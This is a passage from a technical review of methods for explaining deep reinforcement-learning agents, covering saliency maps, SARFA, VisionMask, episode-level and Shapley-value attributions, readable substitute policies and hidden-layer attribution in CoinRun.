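The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Greydanus and colleagues used frames of 80 by 80 pixels and tested every fifth position in each direction, which requires about 256 extra runs per frame. The actor and critic scores are

$$S_\pi = \frac{1}{2} \lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \frac{1}{2} \big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

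where $u$ is the vector of logits for all actions. Squaring removes the sign, so the critic's map doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the value estimate. The actor's map doesn't explain the chosen action in particular, because a change in any action's logit counts equally.

The method blurs only the current frame and does not change these agents' memory, which carries information from earlier frames.

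### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to agents that played three Atari games better than humans. In Pong, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. After watching only the video, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploited a fully predictable opponent.

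The map is weak evidence for that conclusion, although the conclusion may be right. The agent's memory holds the ball's earlier positions, and the network could use them to estimate where the ball is now. Blurring the ball in a single frame might therefore have little effect even if the agent depends on the ball throughout. Greydanus and colleagues also tested the memory by shrinking it by 1% and found that the policy was most sensitive to this just before the ball reached the paddle. They note that the policy might be sensitive to any change at that moment.

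In Space Invaders, the researchers wanted to know whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired into dense groups. The actor's map highlighted a particular alien before the shot, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien after it, shortly before the reward. They took this as evidence of aiming.

In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The critic's saliency map showed little activity at first. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, later reported that the pattern around a tunnel changed when they mirrored the bricks.

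The maps also helped researchers investigate an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. Because the maps showed little response to the ghosts, the researchers checked the game's rewards, which provided separate evidence. Being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero, so the agent received no direct penalty for it.

### The planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues built a test with a known answer by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the most probable action under a strong expert agent's policy. The researchers then used supervised learning to train new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hints. All the agents reached or exceeded human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

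The saliency maps distinguished the groups in all three games. They highlighted the hint pixels for agents trained with real hints and parts of the game for control agents.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. When maps were added to the videos, the share who chose the agent that relied on hints fell from 48% to 26%, and the share who chose the control agent rose from 35% to 58%. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could be due to a second viewing, although many mentioned the highlighted dots when they explained their answers.

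The hint experiment is the best evidence in the paper because the researchers themselves created the agent's dependence on the hints. It shows that the method can detect a strong dependence on a few pixels in a fixed place. It doesn't test the more detailed interpretations, such as aiming or tunnelling, for which nobody knew the right answer in advance. Someone who suspected that an agent relied on the hints could also scramble them during play and see whether its score collapsed.

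### From regions to objects

Li and colleagues compute one score per object instead of one per position. A program finds each object by comparing the frame with stored pictures, covers it with the background colour and runs the agent again. The object's score is

$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

where $s_o$ is the frame without the object. This is occlusion with objects as features. A positive score means that the object raises the value of the chosen action, as a nearby reward might, and a negative score means that it lowers it, as an enemy might. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, present object saliency maps as a method for any deep reinforcement-learning agent.

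Object maps are easier to read than blur maps and take fewer runs, since a frame usually contains only a few objects. However, an object that raises the Q-values of all actions equally gets a high score even though it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

### SARFA and the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this problem with chess. The chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen, and a knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so both the blur method's scores and the object score highlight it. Removing a certain black pawn changes the policy by making a different bishop move more attractive, although the pawn has little to do with the move Stockfish chose.

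Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to exclude both pieces. It first converts the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls when a feature is removed:

$$P(s, \hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s, \hat{a}) - P(s', \hat{a})$$

Puri and colleagues call this specificity. For relevance, they leave out $\hat{a}$, apply a softmax to the other actions, and compute the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ between the distributions after and before the removal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

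$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2 K \Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose an agent has three moves with Q-values $(2, 0, 0)$ and chooses the first. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 2, removing the knight lowers only the first by 2, and removing the pawn raises only the second by 2. The table compares SARFA with the other scores, using the Q-values as logits.

| Removed piece | New Q-values | Squared difference of logits | Object score | SARFA | Squared difference of probabilities |
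|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | $(0, -2, -2)$ | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Knight | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Pawn | $(2, 2, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The blur method's actor score (third column) ranks the queen first, whereas SARFA gives it a score of zero. They differ mainly because the blur score uses logits, and lowering every logit by the same amount produces a large squared difference without changing the policy. When computed from probabilities (last column), the blur score ranks the pieces in the same order as SARFA. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps.

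The relevance term has little effect in this example. Without it (with $K = 1$), the pawn's score would be 0.48 instead of 0.45. More generally, when $\Delta p$ is much smaller than $K$, the harmonic mean is close to $2\Delta p$ whatever the exact value of $K$. If there are only two legal moves, only one alternative remains, so $D_{KL}$ is zero and $K$ is 1. The simpler object score excludes the pawn, though it can't exclude the queen.

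Puri and colleagues report that the harmonic mean works better than either part alone. They asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. In another experiment, 40 players tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
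| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Blur method | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Object score | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The paper's text describes the object maps as marginally better than no map, but by these figures they were much worse. Both experiments test whether a map helps people or agrees with them, rather than whether it is faithful to Stockfish. A map that highlights the pieces in the winning tactic gives the player a clue, even if Stockfish found the move another way.

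SARFA needs only Q-values, so it can explain programs like Stockfish that have no useful gradients. It scores a square by removing the piece on it, so it can't score an empty square, even though an open line is often the reason for a chess move. Blurring has a similar limitation because it doesn't change a uniform area. SARFA also removes one piece at a time, so it can miss two pieces that do the same job.

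### Training a network to produce the maps

VisionMask learns to produce maps instead of testing each region separately. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train an image-segmentation network that takes a frame and outputs one mask $m_i$ for every possible action $i$. Each mask has values from 0 to 1, and the program uses it to make a partly hidden frame:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

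where $r$ is a replacement, usually the game's background. The agent itself doesn't change. During training, the program runs the agent on the hidden frames and adjusts the masks to meet four aims:

- With the chosen action's mask, the agent should still choose that action.
- With another action's mask, the logit of the chosen action should be lower.
- With a mask reversed, so that only the supposedly unimportant pixels remain, the agent should give every action the same probability.
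- Each mask should cover only a small part of the frame.

The third aim doesn't suit every agent. A driving agent may accelerate confidently on an empty road, so hiding all the cars wouldn't make its actions equally likely. The formula for the fourth aim also doesn't match its description, because Zuo and colleagues want the masks of unchosen actions to be free to shrink to nothing, but the formula penalizes masks that are smaller than a target size as well as those that are larger.

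VisionMask was compared with five other methods in six environments. Accuracy was measured as the share of frames on which the agent chose the same action after everything outside the highlighted region was hidden. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask scored 95.9%, the next-best trained method scored 92.2%, and the blur method and SARFA each scored 16.9%. VisionMask also had the best deletion and insertion scores in every environment, except for deletion in Super Mario Bros. Some margins were tiny, though. In the shooting game VizDoom, its deletion score was 14.2, against 14.4 for the next-best method (lower is better).

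The accuracy result is partly built in, because VisionMask trains its masks to preserve the agent's action when the rest of the frame is hidden, while blur and SARFA scores were not designed to serve as masks. The trained network may also learn to predict the agent's action and then reveal any pattern that triggers it, whether or not the agent used that pattern in the full frame. Removing whole objects tests more directly whether the agent relied on them. In one frame, VisionMask highlighted a piranha plant while Mario moved left, and when the plant was removed, the agent jumped right instead.

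Zuo and colleagues also showed nine examples to 63 people, and over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent. They didn't show maps from other methods for comparison.

### Robots with continuous actions

A game agent usually picks from a short list of actions, but a robot often outputs numbers such as speeds or joint movements. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) explain a robot that outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, based on 15 distance readings from a laser scanner and the position of its goal. They take the absolute value of the gradient of the forward speed with respect to each distance reading, rescale the results from 0 to 1, and highlight the objects that the laser beams hit.

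This map omits anything that affects only the turning speed, such as an obstacle the robot steers around without slowing down. The rescaling also gives at least one beam the maximum score of 1, even when no beam has much effect.

De Heuvel and colleagues asked 24 people in virtual reality to rank five objects by their importance to the robot. The rankings agreed better with the gradient scores when the highlights were visible (rank correlation 0.52, against 0.42 without them). Since the highlights displayed those scores, the study tested whether people could read the display, not whether the scores were faithful.

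A diffusion policy generates each robot action by denoising, much as an image generator produces a picture. This makes it harder to explain than a policy that chooses from a list of actions, for which the analyst can differentiate the log-probability of the sampled action. A diffusion policy doesn't output such a probability, and computing one would mean accounting for the whole denoising process.

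*CUPID* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) use the denoising loss as a substitute:

$$\ell(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{i, \epsilon} \big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}\, a + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_i}\, \epsilon,\; s,\; i\big) \big\rVert^2$$

One method adds noise $\epsilon$ to the action $a$ at a random step $i$ and measures the network $\epsilon_\theta$'s loss in predicting that noise, given the observation $s$. A lower loss suggests a more probable action. Kong and colleagues used a similar relation between loss and probability to measure a prompt's effect on an image.

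Both works use the loss to trace a policy's performance to its training examples, which requires gradients with respect to the network's weights. An analyst could instead differentiate the loss with respect to the observation to get a saliency map for one action. The map would have to be averaged over many noise samples. It would also be approximate, because the loss corresponds to a lower bound on the log-probability, and the bound can change by a different amount than the log-probability.

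### Following a change through the whole episode

Each map described so far explains a policy's behavior at a single moment. A robot that briefly loses its camera image may make a small error and correct it, or miss the object and fail several seconds later. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measures such delayed effects in vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which control a robot using camera images, readings of its own position, and a written instruction.

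They studied OpenVLA-OFT, which produces eight actions each time it receives new inputs, on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The policy has four kinds of input, or modalities: a fixed camera, a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot's position readings and the instruction. The method works as follows:

1. Record one successful episode and divide it into phases wherever the robot's actions change sharply. The tasks had three to six phases.
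2. Treat each modality in each phase as one feature, such as "wrist camera in phase 2".
3. Replace some of these features with uninformative inputs, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and run the episode again from the same starting point.
4. Record whether the robot completes the task. Repeat with many different sets of features, and compute each feature's Shapley value for success.

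In step 3, the simulator produces new observations as the robot moves, so an early mistake changes the observations the policy receives later. The attributed score is the probability of completing the task, so the method needs neither gradients nor action probabilities. It could therefore, in principle, explain a diffusion policy, though Kim and Park tested only OpenVLA-OFT.

The method requires many simulated episodes. Kim and Park used 128 random orders of the features. With five phases there are 20 features, and each order requires 21 episodes, so the total is 2,688 episodes for one task and one kind of replacement.

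In 25 of the 30 tasks, the modality with the highest attribution changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In tasks that differed in their goals, the instruction mattered most early on, while the wrist camera and position readings mattered more later. In tasks that differed in the object to handle, the wrist camera was important at first and the fixed camera towards the end. The rankings were fairly similar whether Kim and Park used grey images, blur or noise as replacements (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82).

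They also ran deletion and insertion tests on whole episodes, replacing or keeping only the top one to five features. Their deletion score measures the loss of success, so higher scores are better on both tests.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
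| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA clearly beat scores based on the immediate change in the action, the closest equivalent to ordinary saliency scores, on both tests. It did not clearly beat Shapley values computed separately for each phase. Insertion scores were low for every method, probably because a robot with only five of its 12 to 24 features rarely completes a task.

Some pairs of earlier and later features seemed partly redundant. Kim and Park selected these pairs for their negative interaction, which means that the later feature adds more to the success rate when the earlier one is missing. It added 0.082 when the earlier feature was missing and 0.025 when it was present. Because the selection guarantees a difference in this direction, a better test is their check of 38 such pairs on fresh combinations of features, where the average interaction was still negative ($-0.066$,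 95% confidence interval $-0.106$ to $-0.029$). In these cases the robot often completed the task without returning to its original path.

The phases come from one successful episode per task, and their time boundaries stay fixed in every rerun. If a missing camera image delays the robot by two seconds, the method may remove an input meant for the placing phase while the robot is still reaching for the object.

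## Shapley values for an agent's behaviour, performance and value estimates

An attribution could explain what an agent does, how much reward it collects, or how much reward it expects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that earlier work overlooked the collected reward. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines a separate set of Shapley values for each of the three. Its framework is called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning).

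Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, but the road to the left is equally long. The arrow therefore determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how far it drives. The distance on the sign doesn't influence a car that only follows arrows, but an observer could use it to estimate how much of the journey is left.

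### Three games on one state

Shapley values require a characteristic function, $v(C)$, which gives the score when the agent observes only the features in the set $C$. Beechey and colleagues fill in the hidden features from the states the agent visits under its policy $\pi$. Let $s$ be the state to explain and $s_C$ the values of its features in $C$. The distribution $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ gives the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that the features in $C$ have the values $s_C$.

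For behaviour, the characteristic function is the average probability of action $a$ over the matching states:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

Among all policies that use only the known features, this average has the smallest mean squared error relative to the original policy. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, the mean action replaces the probability.

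For value estimates, the same average applies to the estimate $\hat{V}$:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \hat{V}(s')$$

Performance needs a different construction, because hiding a feature can change what the agent does and therefore what it earns. The analyst defines a substitute policy $\mu$, which uses the averaged action probabilities whenever the agent is in state $s$ and follows the original policy everywhere else. The characteristic function is the expected return of this substitute:

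$$v_{\text{performance}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

A small gridworld from both papers shows how the three differ. The agent knows its $x$ and $y$ coordinates, loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching a goal. Episodes start in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. The best policy goes east from square 1 to square 2, then north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. An agent following this policy visits square 1 in half the episodes and the other three squares in all of them, so it makes $1/7$ of its moves from square 1 and $2/7$ from each of the others.

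Suppose the agent is in square 1 and knows neither coordinate. It goes east with probability $1/7$ and north otherwise, but when it goes north it loses a point and stays in place. It needs seven attempts on average to leave and then collects 7 points from square 2 onwards, so its expected return is $-7 + 7 = 0$. If it knows only $y$, which squares 1 and 2 share, it goes east with probability $1/3$ and its expected return is $-3 + 7 = 4$. If it knows $x$, it can tell that it is in square 1, so it goes east at once and its expected return is 6. The table also gives the corresponding values for an exact value function.

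| Known in square 1 | Chance of going east | Expected return | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of $x$** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of $y$** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

Both coordinates help the agent perform well because knowing them lets it leave square 1. But they lower the value estimate because they show that the agent is further from the goal than usual.

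### Why value estimates don't explain performance

Researchers had already applied Lundberg and Lee's SHAP software to value functions, for example in controllers for power grids. Beechey and colleagues use an even simpler gridworld, in which going north is best everywhere, to show that the results don't measure each feature's contribution to performance, even though a value function estimates how well the agent will do.

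The grid has two starting squares side by side, two squares above them, and a goal above each of those. With the same rewards as before, the agent earns 8 from a starting square and 9 from a square in the row above. It visits all four squares equally often, so the estimate is 8.5 when neither $x$ nor $y$ is known. Knowing that $y = 1$ lowers the estimate to 8, whether or not $x$ is known. The Shapley value of $y$ in a starting square is therefore $-0.5$, and that of $x$ is 0.

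But the agent goes north no matter which coordinates are hidden, so it always earns 8 from that square. Neither coordinate affects its performance, so both have a performance Shapley value of 0. The Shapley values for the value function are different because that function estimates the return of an agent that observes the full state, and hiding $y$ from the estimate doesn't change that agent's behaviour.

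The opposite error is also possible. A perfect noughts and crosses agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is 0 in every state and all the value attributions are 0. The performance attributions instead highlight the two opposing marks that the agent must block to avoid losing.

Attributions for value estimates can still help us judge whether a situation is good or bad. Beechey and colleagues studied a game in which the agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either, aiming for a total of at least 10. In every state, a die lowered the value estimate exactly when the best policy would re-roll it. A critic's saliency map can help with the same judgement, and should be read as an explanation of the agent's expectations.

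### How performance differs from behaviour

A feature can also make the best action more likely without improving performance by the same amount. In another gridworld from the 2023 paper, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action in one square, but the two contribute equally to the return. Knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely, which cancels its advantage.

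Knowing only part of the state can even make an agent perform worse. In square 2 of the gridworld in the table, the best action is north. An agent that knows only $y$ can't rule out being in square 1, so it sometimes goes east and wastes a move. The Shapley values for performance are 0.33 for $x$ and $-0.17$ for $y$.

These scores describe what happens when a feature is hidden in one state. To measure a feature's importance to the whole task, Beechey and colleagues hide it in every state, compute the Shapley values for the return from each state, and average them over the states the policy visits. They report 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$ in the same gridworld. The definitions give 0.86 and 0.36, and the published figures appear to result from swapping the weights of squares 1 and 2. Either way, $x$ ranks above $y$. Averaging is informative for performance but not for action probabilities,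 because a feature's average contribution to an action's probability is always zero.

Comparing attributions for performance and behaviour can also test an interpretation. In a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for performance. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The attributions for behaviour supported this, since each unopened square raised the probability that the agent would open it.

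A plausible interpretation can still be wrong. The 2023 paper explained why a taxi's $y$ coordinate mattered more than its $x$ coordinate in one state of a driving game, but the 2025 paper reports that the two had been swapped by accident.

### What the hidden features are filled with

The Shapley values depend on what the analyst assumes about hidden features. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that sees a road sign reading "right, 10 miles" and then one reading "left, 2 miles". If the analyst fills in a hidden feature from states that match the visible one, either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the sign. At the first junction, the two features then each receive a credit of 0.25 for turning right, even if the car's program reads only the direction.

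The usual alternative is marginal filling, which draws the hidden features from all visited states without regard to the known ones. If the program reads only the direction, this gives 0.5 to the direction and 0 to the distance. Any feature the policy never uses gets 0 under marginal filling. But marginal filling, like substituting a baseline value, can create inputs that never occur, such as a sign reading "right, 2 miles".

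Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states, partly because neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree. But matching states can credit a feature that the policy ignores, which is a serious error if the goal is to find out what the policy's computation depends on. They are better suited to finding out which features carry the information needed to reproduce the agent's action.

Correlated features share credit for the same reason. If one feature causes another, an analyst might want to credit only the cause. Beechey and colleagues mention a causal variant of Shapley values that does this, but it requires knowing the causal relationships in advance.

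The attributions also depend on how often the agent visits other states. If every episode in the gridworld from the table started in square 1, the agent would visit all four squares equally often. The performance attributions in square 1 would fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, even though neither the policy nor the square would change.

These scores also don't predict what would happen if a sensor failed. The substitute policy averages the actions that the agent takes in other states, whereas a real policy with a broken sensor would receive corrupted input and might act differently. Kim and Park's experiments with grey or blurred camera images address sensor failure more directly.

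### Learning to approximate the scores

Exact Shapley values quickly require too much computation as the number of features $n$ grows, because each of the $2^n$ subsets of features needs an average over the states. Shapley values for performance require even more, because every pair of a state and a subset defines a different substitute policy, whose return must be estimated. A game with only 8 features and 53 states has $256 \times 53 = 13{,}568$ such pairs.

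Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. Their method, FastSVERL, has up to three stages:

1. A network learns the characteristic function for behaviour. It receives a state with some features replaced by an impossible value, and tries to predict the action probabilities that the agent would have in the complete state. Many states look identical once features are hidden, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, which is the quantity required.
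2. To explain performance, a further network learns the expected returns. It takes the state to explain and the set of known features as extra inputs, so one network covers all the substitute policies.
3. A final network learns the Shapley values. For random subsets $C$, it adjusts its outputs $\hat{\phi}_i$ to reduce

$$\Big( v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat{\phi}_i \Big)^2$$

The best solution is the exact Shapley values if subsets are drawn in suitable proportions and the attributions must sum to the total change in the score. The method enforces this sum afterwards by dividing any remainder equally among the features.

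To explain value estimates, the first network predicts the estimate instead of the action probabilities, and the second stage isn't needed.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the method against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 at all three stages, but the typical error could still be almost 0.1, enough to reorder features with similar scores. The later networks were less accurate when they learned from the earlier networks' estimates than from exact values, so errors also accumulated.

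In a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions and side length, the amount of training required grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. Training also converged reliably in much larger versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest has at least 280 billion states, and the behaviour network and the Shapley network each converged on it after roughly a million updates. Nobody can compute the exact Shapley values for these games, so convergence shows that the networks learned something stable but doesn't confirm that the attributions are correct.

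A variant skips the first stage. For each training example, it draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability in that state instead of the average. A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. Drawing a matching state is easy with 53 states, but may be much harder when the agent rarely sees the same feature values twice.

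### Building a readable substitute policy

A Shapley value explains one state, but a user may want a description of the whole policy. SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses Shapley values to build a simpler, readable policy. Qian and Zhao (2026) write in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that the original method works in simple control tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. SILVER collects each state's Shapley values into a vector and groups similar vectors. It then finds points on the boundary between the groups and fits a linear regression to the corresponding states.

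With more than two actions, the position of a boundary point no longer determines which action it represents, so Qian and Zhao label each boundary state with the action the original agent would take there. They also try decision trees and logistic regression. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, they form nine groups of Shapley vectors and take one boundary point for each pair of groups, 36 in total. They report that the substitute policies perform competitively and help people understand the agent, but 36 examples are very few for learning a nine-action policy.

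*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary points and instead trains the substitute on every state visited in 1,000 recorded episodes per environment, with each state labelled with the agent's action. It still computes Shapley vectors, but only to describe which features matter. The substitute's performance is therefore evidence for imitating an agent on plenty of data, but is not evidence for using Shapley values to build the imitation.

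Qian and colleagues tested ReShap on two Atari games and one simulated physics task, with agents trained by three algorithms. They report competitive task performance, with decision trees generally best and linear regression worst in most settings. One likely reason for linear regression's weaker results is that it treats the action's number as a quantity, as if action 7 were more of something than action 3. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents always chose the same action, so its Shapley values were close to zero, even for features that might be important for playing well.

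Both methods first use a neural network to compress the game's frames into 16 numbers, and the substitute policy takes these numbers as input. In Qian and Zhao's example, a decision tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then tests features 4 and 2, and chooses action 7. A person can follow these steps without knowing what the features mean, such as whether feature 12 represents a ghost, a wall or some mixture of the two.

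## Hidden layers and learned simulators of an agent's environment

A saliency map of one frame can't show a cause that lies in an earlier frame. For example, an agent may jump because of a buzzsaw it saw a second ago that is now hidden behind an enemy. The cause may also be one of the agent's own past actions. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft by Sharkey, Braun and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that presses a switch, which turns on a light. The agent's response to the light depends on its having pressed the switch, but the press affects the response through the environment, outside the agent's network.

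The loop between agent and environment has three parts:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = E(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1})$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t from the observation $o_t$ and the memory $h_{t-1}$. The environment $E$ then moves to a new state, which determines the next observation. Gradients can pass through $\pi$, which is a neural network, but usually not through $E$, because a game program or a physical room provides no derivatives.

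Suppose an agent without memory steers towards the middle of a road. It observes its position and moves by $a_t = -0.5\, o_t$, so its next position is $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. A gradient map of the second action gives $-0.5$ to the second observation and nothing to the first. But if the agent had misread its first position by 1, its first move would have changed by $-0.5$, its second position by $-0.5$ and its second move by 0.25. The chain rule gives the same result:

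$$\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial o_1} = \frac{\partial a_2}{\partial o_2} \cdot \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial a_1} \cdot \frac{\partial a_1}{\partial o_1} = (-0.5)(1)(-0.5) = 0.25$$

The middle factor belongs to the environment, and a map of the agent's network alone leaves it out.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) works through six typical questions about agents and argues that answering each one requires experiments that manipulate the system, rather than observation alone.

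### Attribution from a hidden layer

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level, and the game generates a new layout for every level. The agent has no memory, and the game draws the agent's velocity in a corner of the frame, so the agent uses only the current frame. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for time.

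Hilton and colleagues attributed the value estimate to a hidden layer instead of to pixels:

1. Split the value function at the third of the network's five convolutional layers, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The activations $A(x)$ consist of 32 channels, each a grid of positions.
2. Apply Integrated Gradients to $F$, with all-zero activations as the baseline. The attributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$.
3. Do this for a few thousand frames, and put the results in a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel.
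4. Factorize the table with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each row as a sum of a few shared directions with non-negative weights.
5. Name each direction by looking at the frames and positions where it is strongest.

The factorization can't handle negative numbers, so they separated the positive and negative attributions first. Factorizing the activations themselves also gave meaningful directions, but the attributions worked better because they reflect whether a response affects the value estimate as well as whether it occurs. In one example, the four directions matched buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

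With these labels, a researcher can step through an episode and see which objects raise or lower the value estimate. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid hitting it. The researchers assembled this explanation from several frames, since no single map contains it.

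They also searched for moments when an episode turned out unusually well or badly compared with the agent's estimate. At one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, and the map attributed the jump to a false coin detection, where a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

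These readings are plausible, but they come from frames in which the attributions are least reliable. Hilton and colleagues note that in the frame with the imaginary buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions, and part of the total attribution lay outside the labelled directions. A simple check would be to paint over the yellow-brown shape and recompute the value estimate.

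The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Suppose every level ends with a coin and a long wall, and the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on ordinary levels, so we can't tell them apart there. Nor can we tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just running to the end of the level. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an agent that ignored the coin after researchers moved it.

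### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction labelled "buzzsaw", the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that points along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, so that everything after the hidden layer works without that direction. The directions were each close to a single channel, so the edit nearly amounts to switching that channel off.

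They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. For the last row, they left the network unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
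| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit is good evidence that the label is right, because buzzsaw failures became 34 times as common while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The second edit was less precise than the researchers suggest. They report no measurable effect on other abilities, but the number of levels with collisions with enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have missed many of these enemies while they were still moving left.

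The gap between 12.76% and 32.20% shows that the edited agent could still partly detect buzzsaws. The edit produced only 39% of the extra failures that invisibility did, and repeating the procedure never produced more than about 50%. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Those other ways must run through the same hidden layer, since the network has no connections that skip layers. So the remaining information about buzzsaws is in directions that have a different label or no label.

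A map of the "buzzsaw" direction therefore understates how much the agent depends on buzzsaws, even though the attributions over all 32 channels satisfy completeness. But the 39% doesn't measure how much information the direction carries, because an agent that detects buzzsaws only faintly might still avoid most of them.

### The diversity hypothesis

This method needs a network whose hidden directions correspond to recognizable objects. Hilton and colleagues suggest that such directions tend to arise if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at the same level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found directions in the network that correspond to objects. They propose that an agent trained on data with little variety can memorize it, so the agent doesn't need to learn features that generalize.

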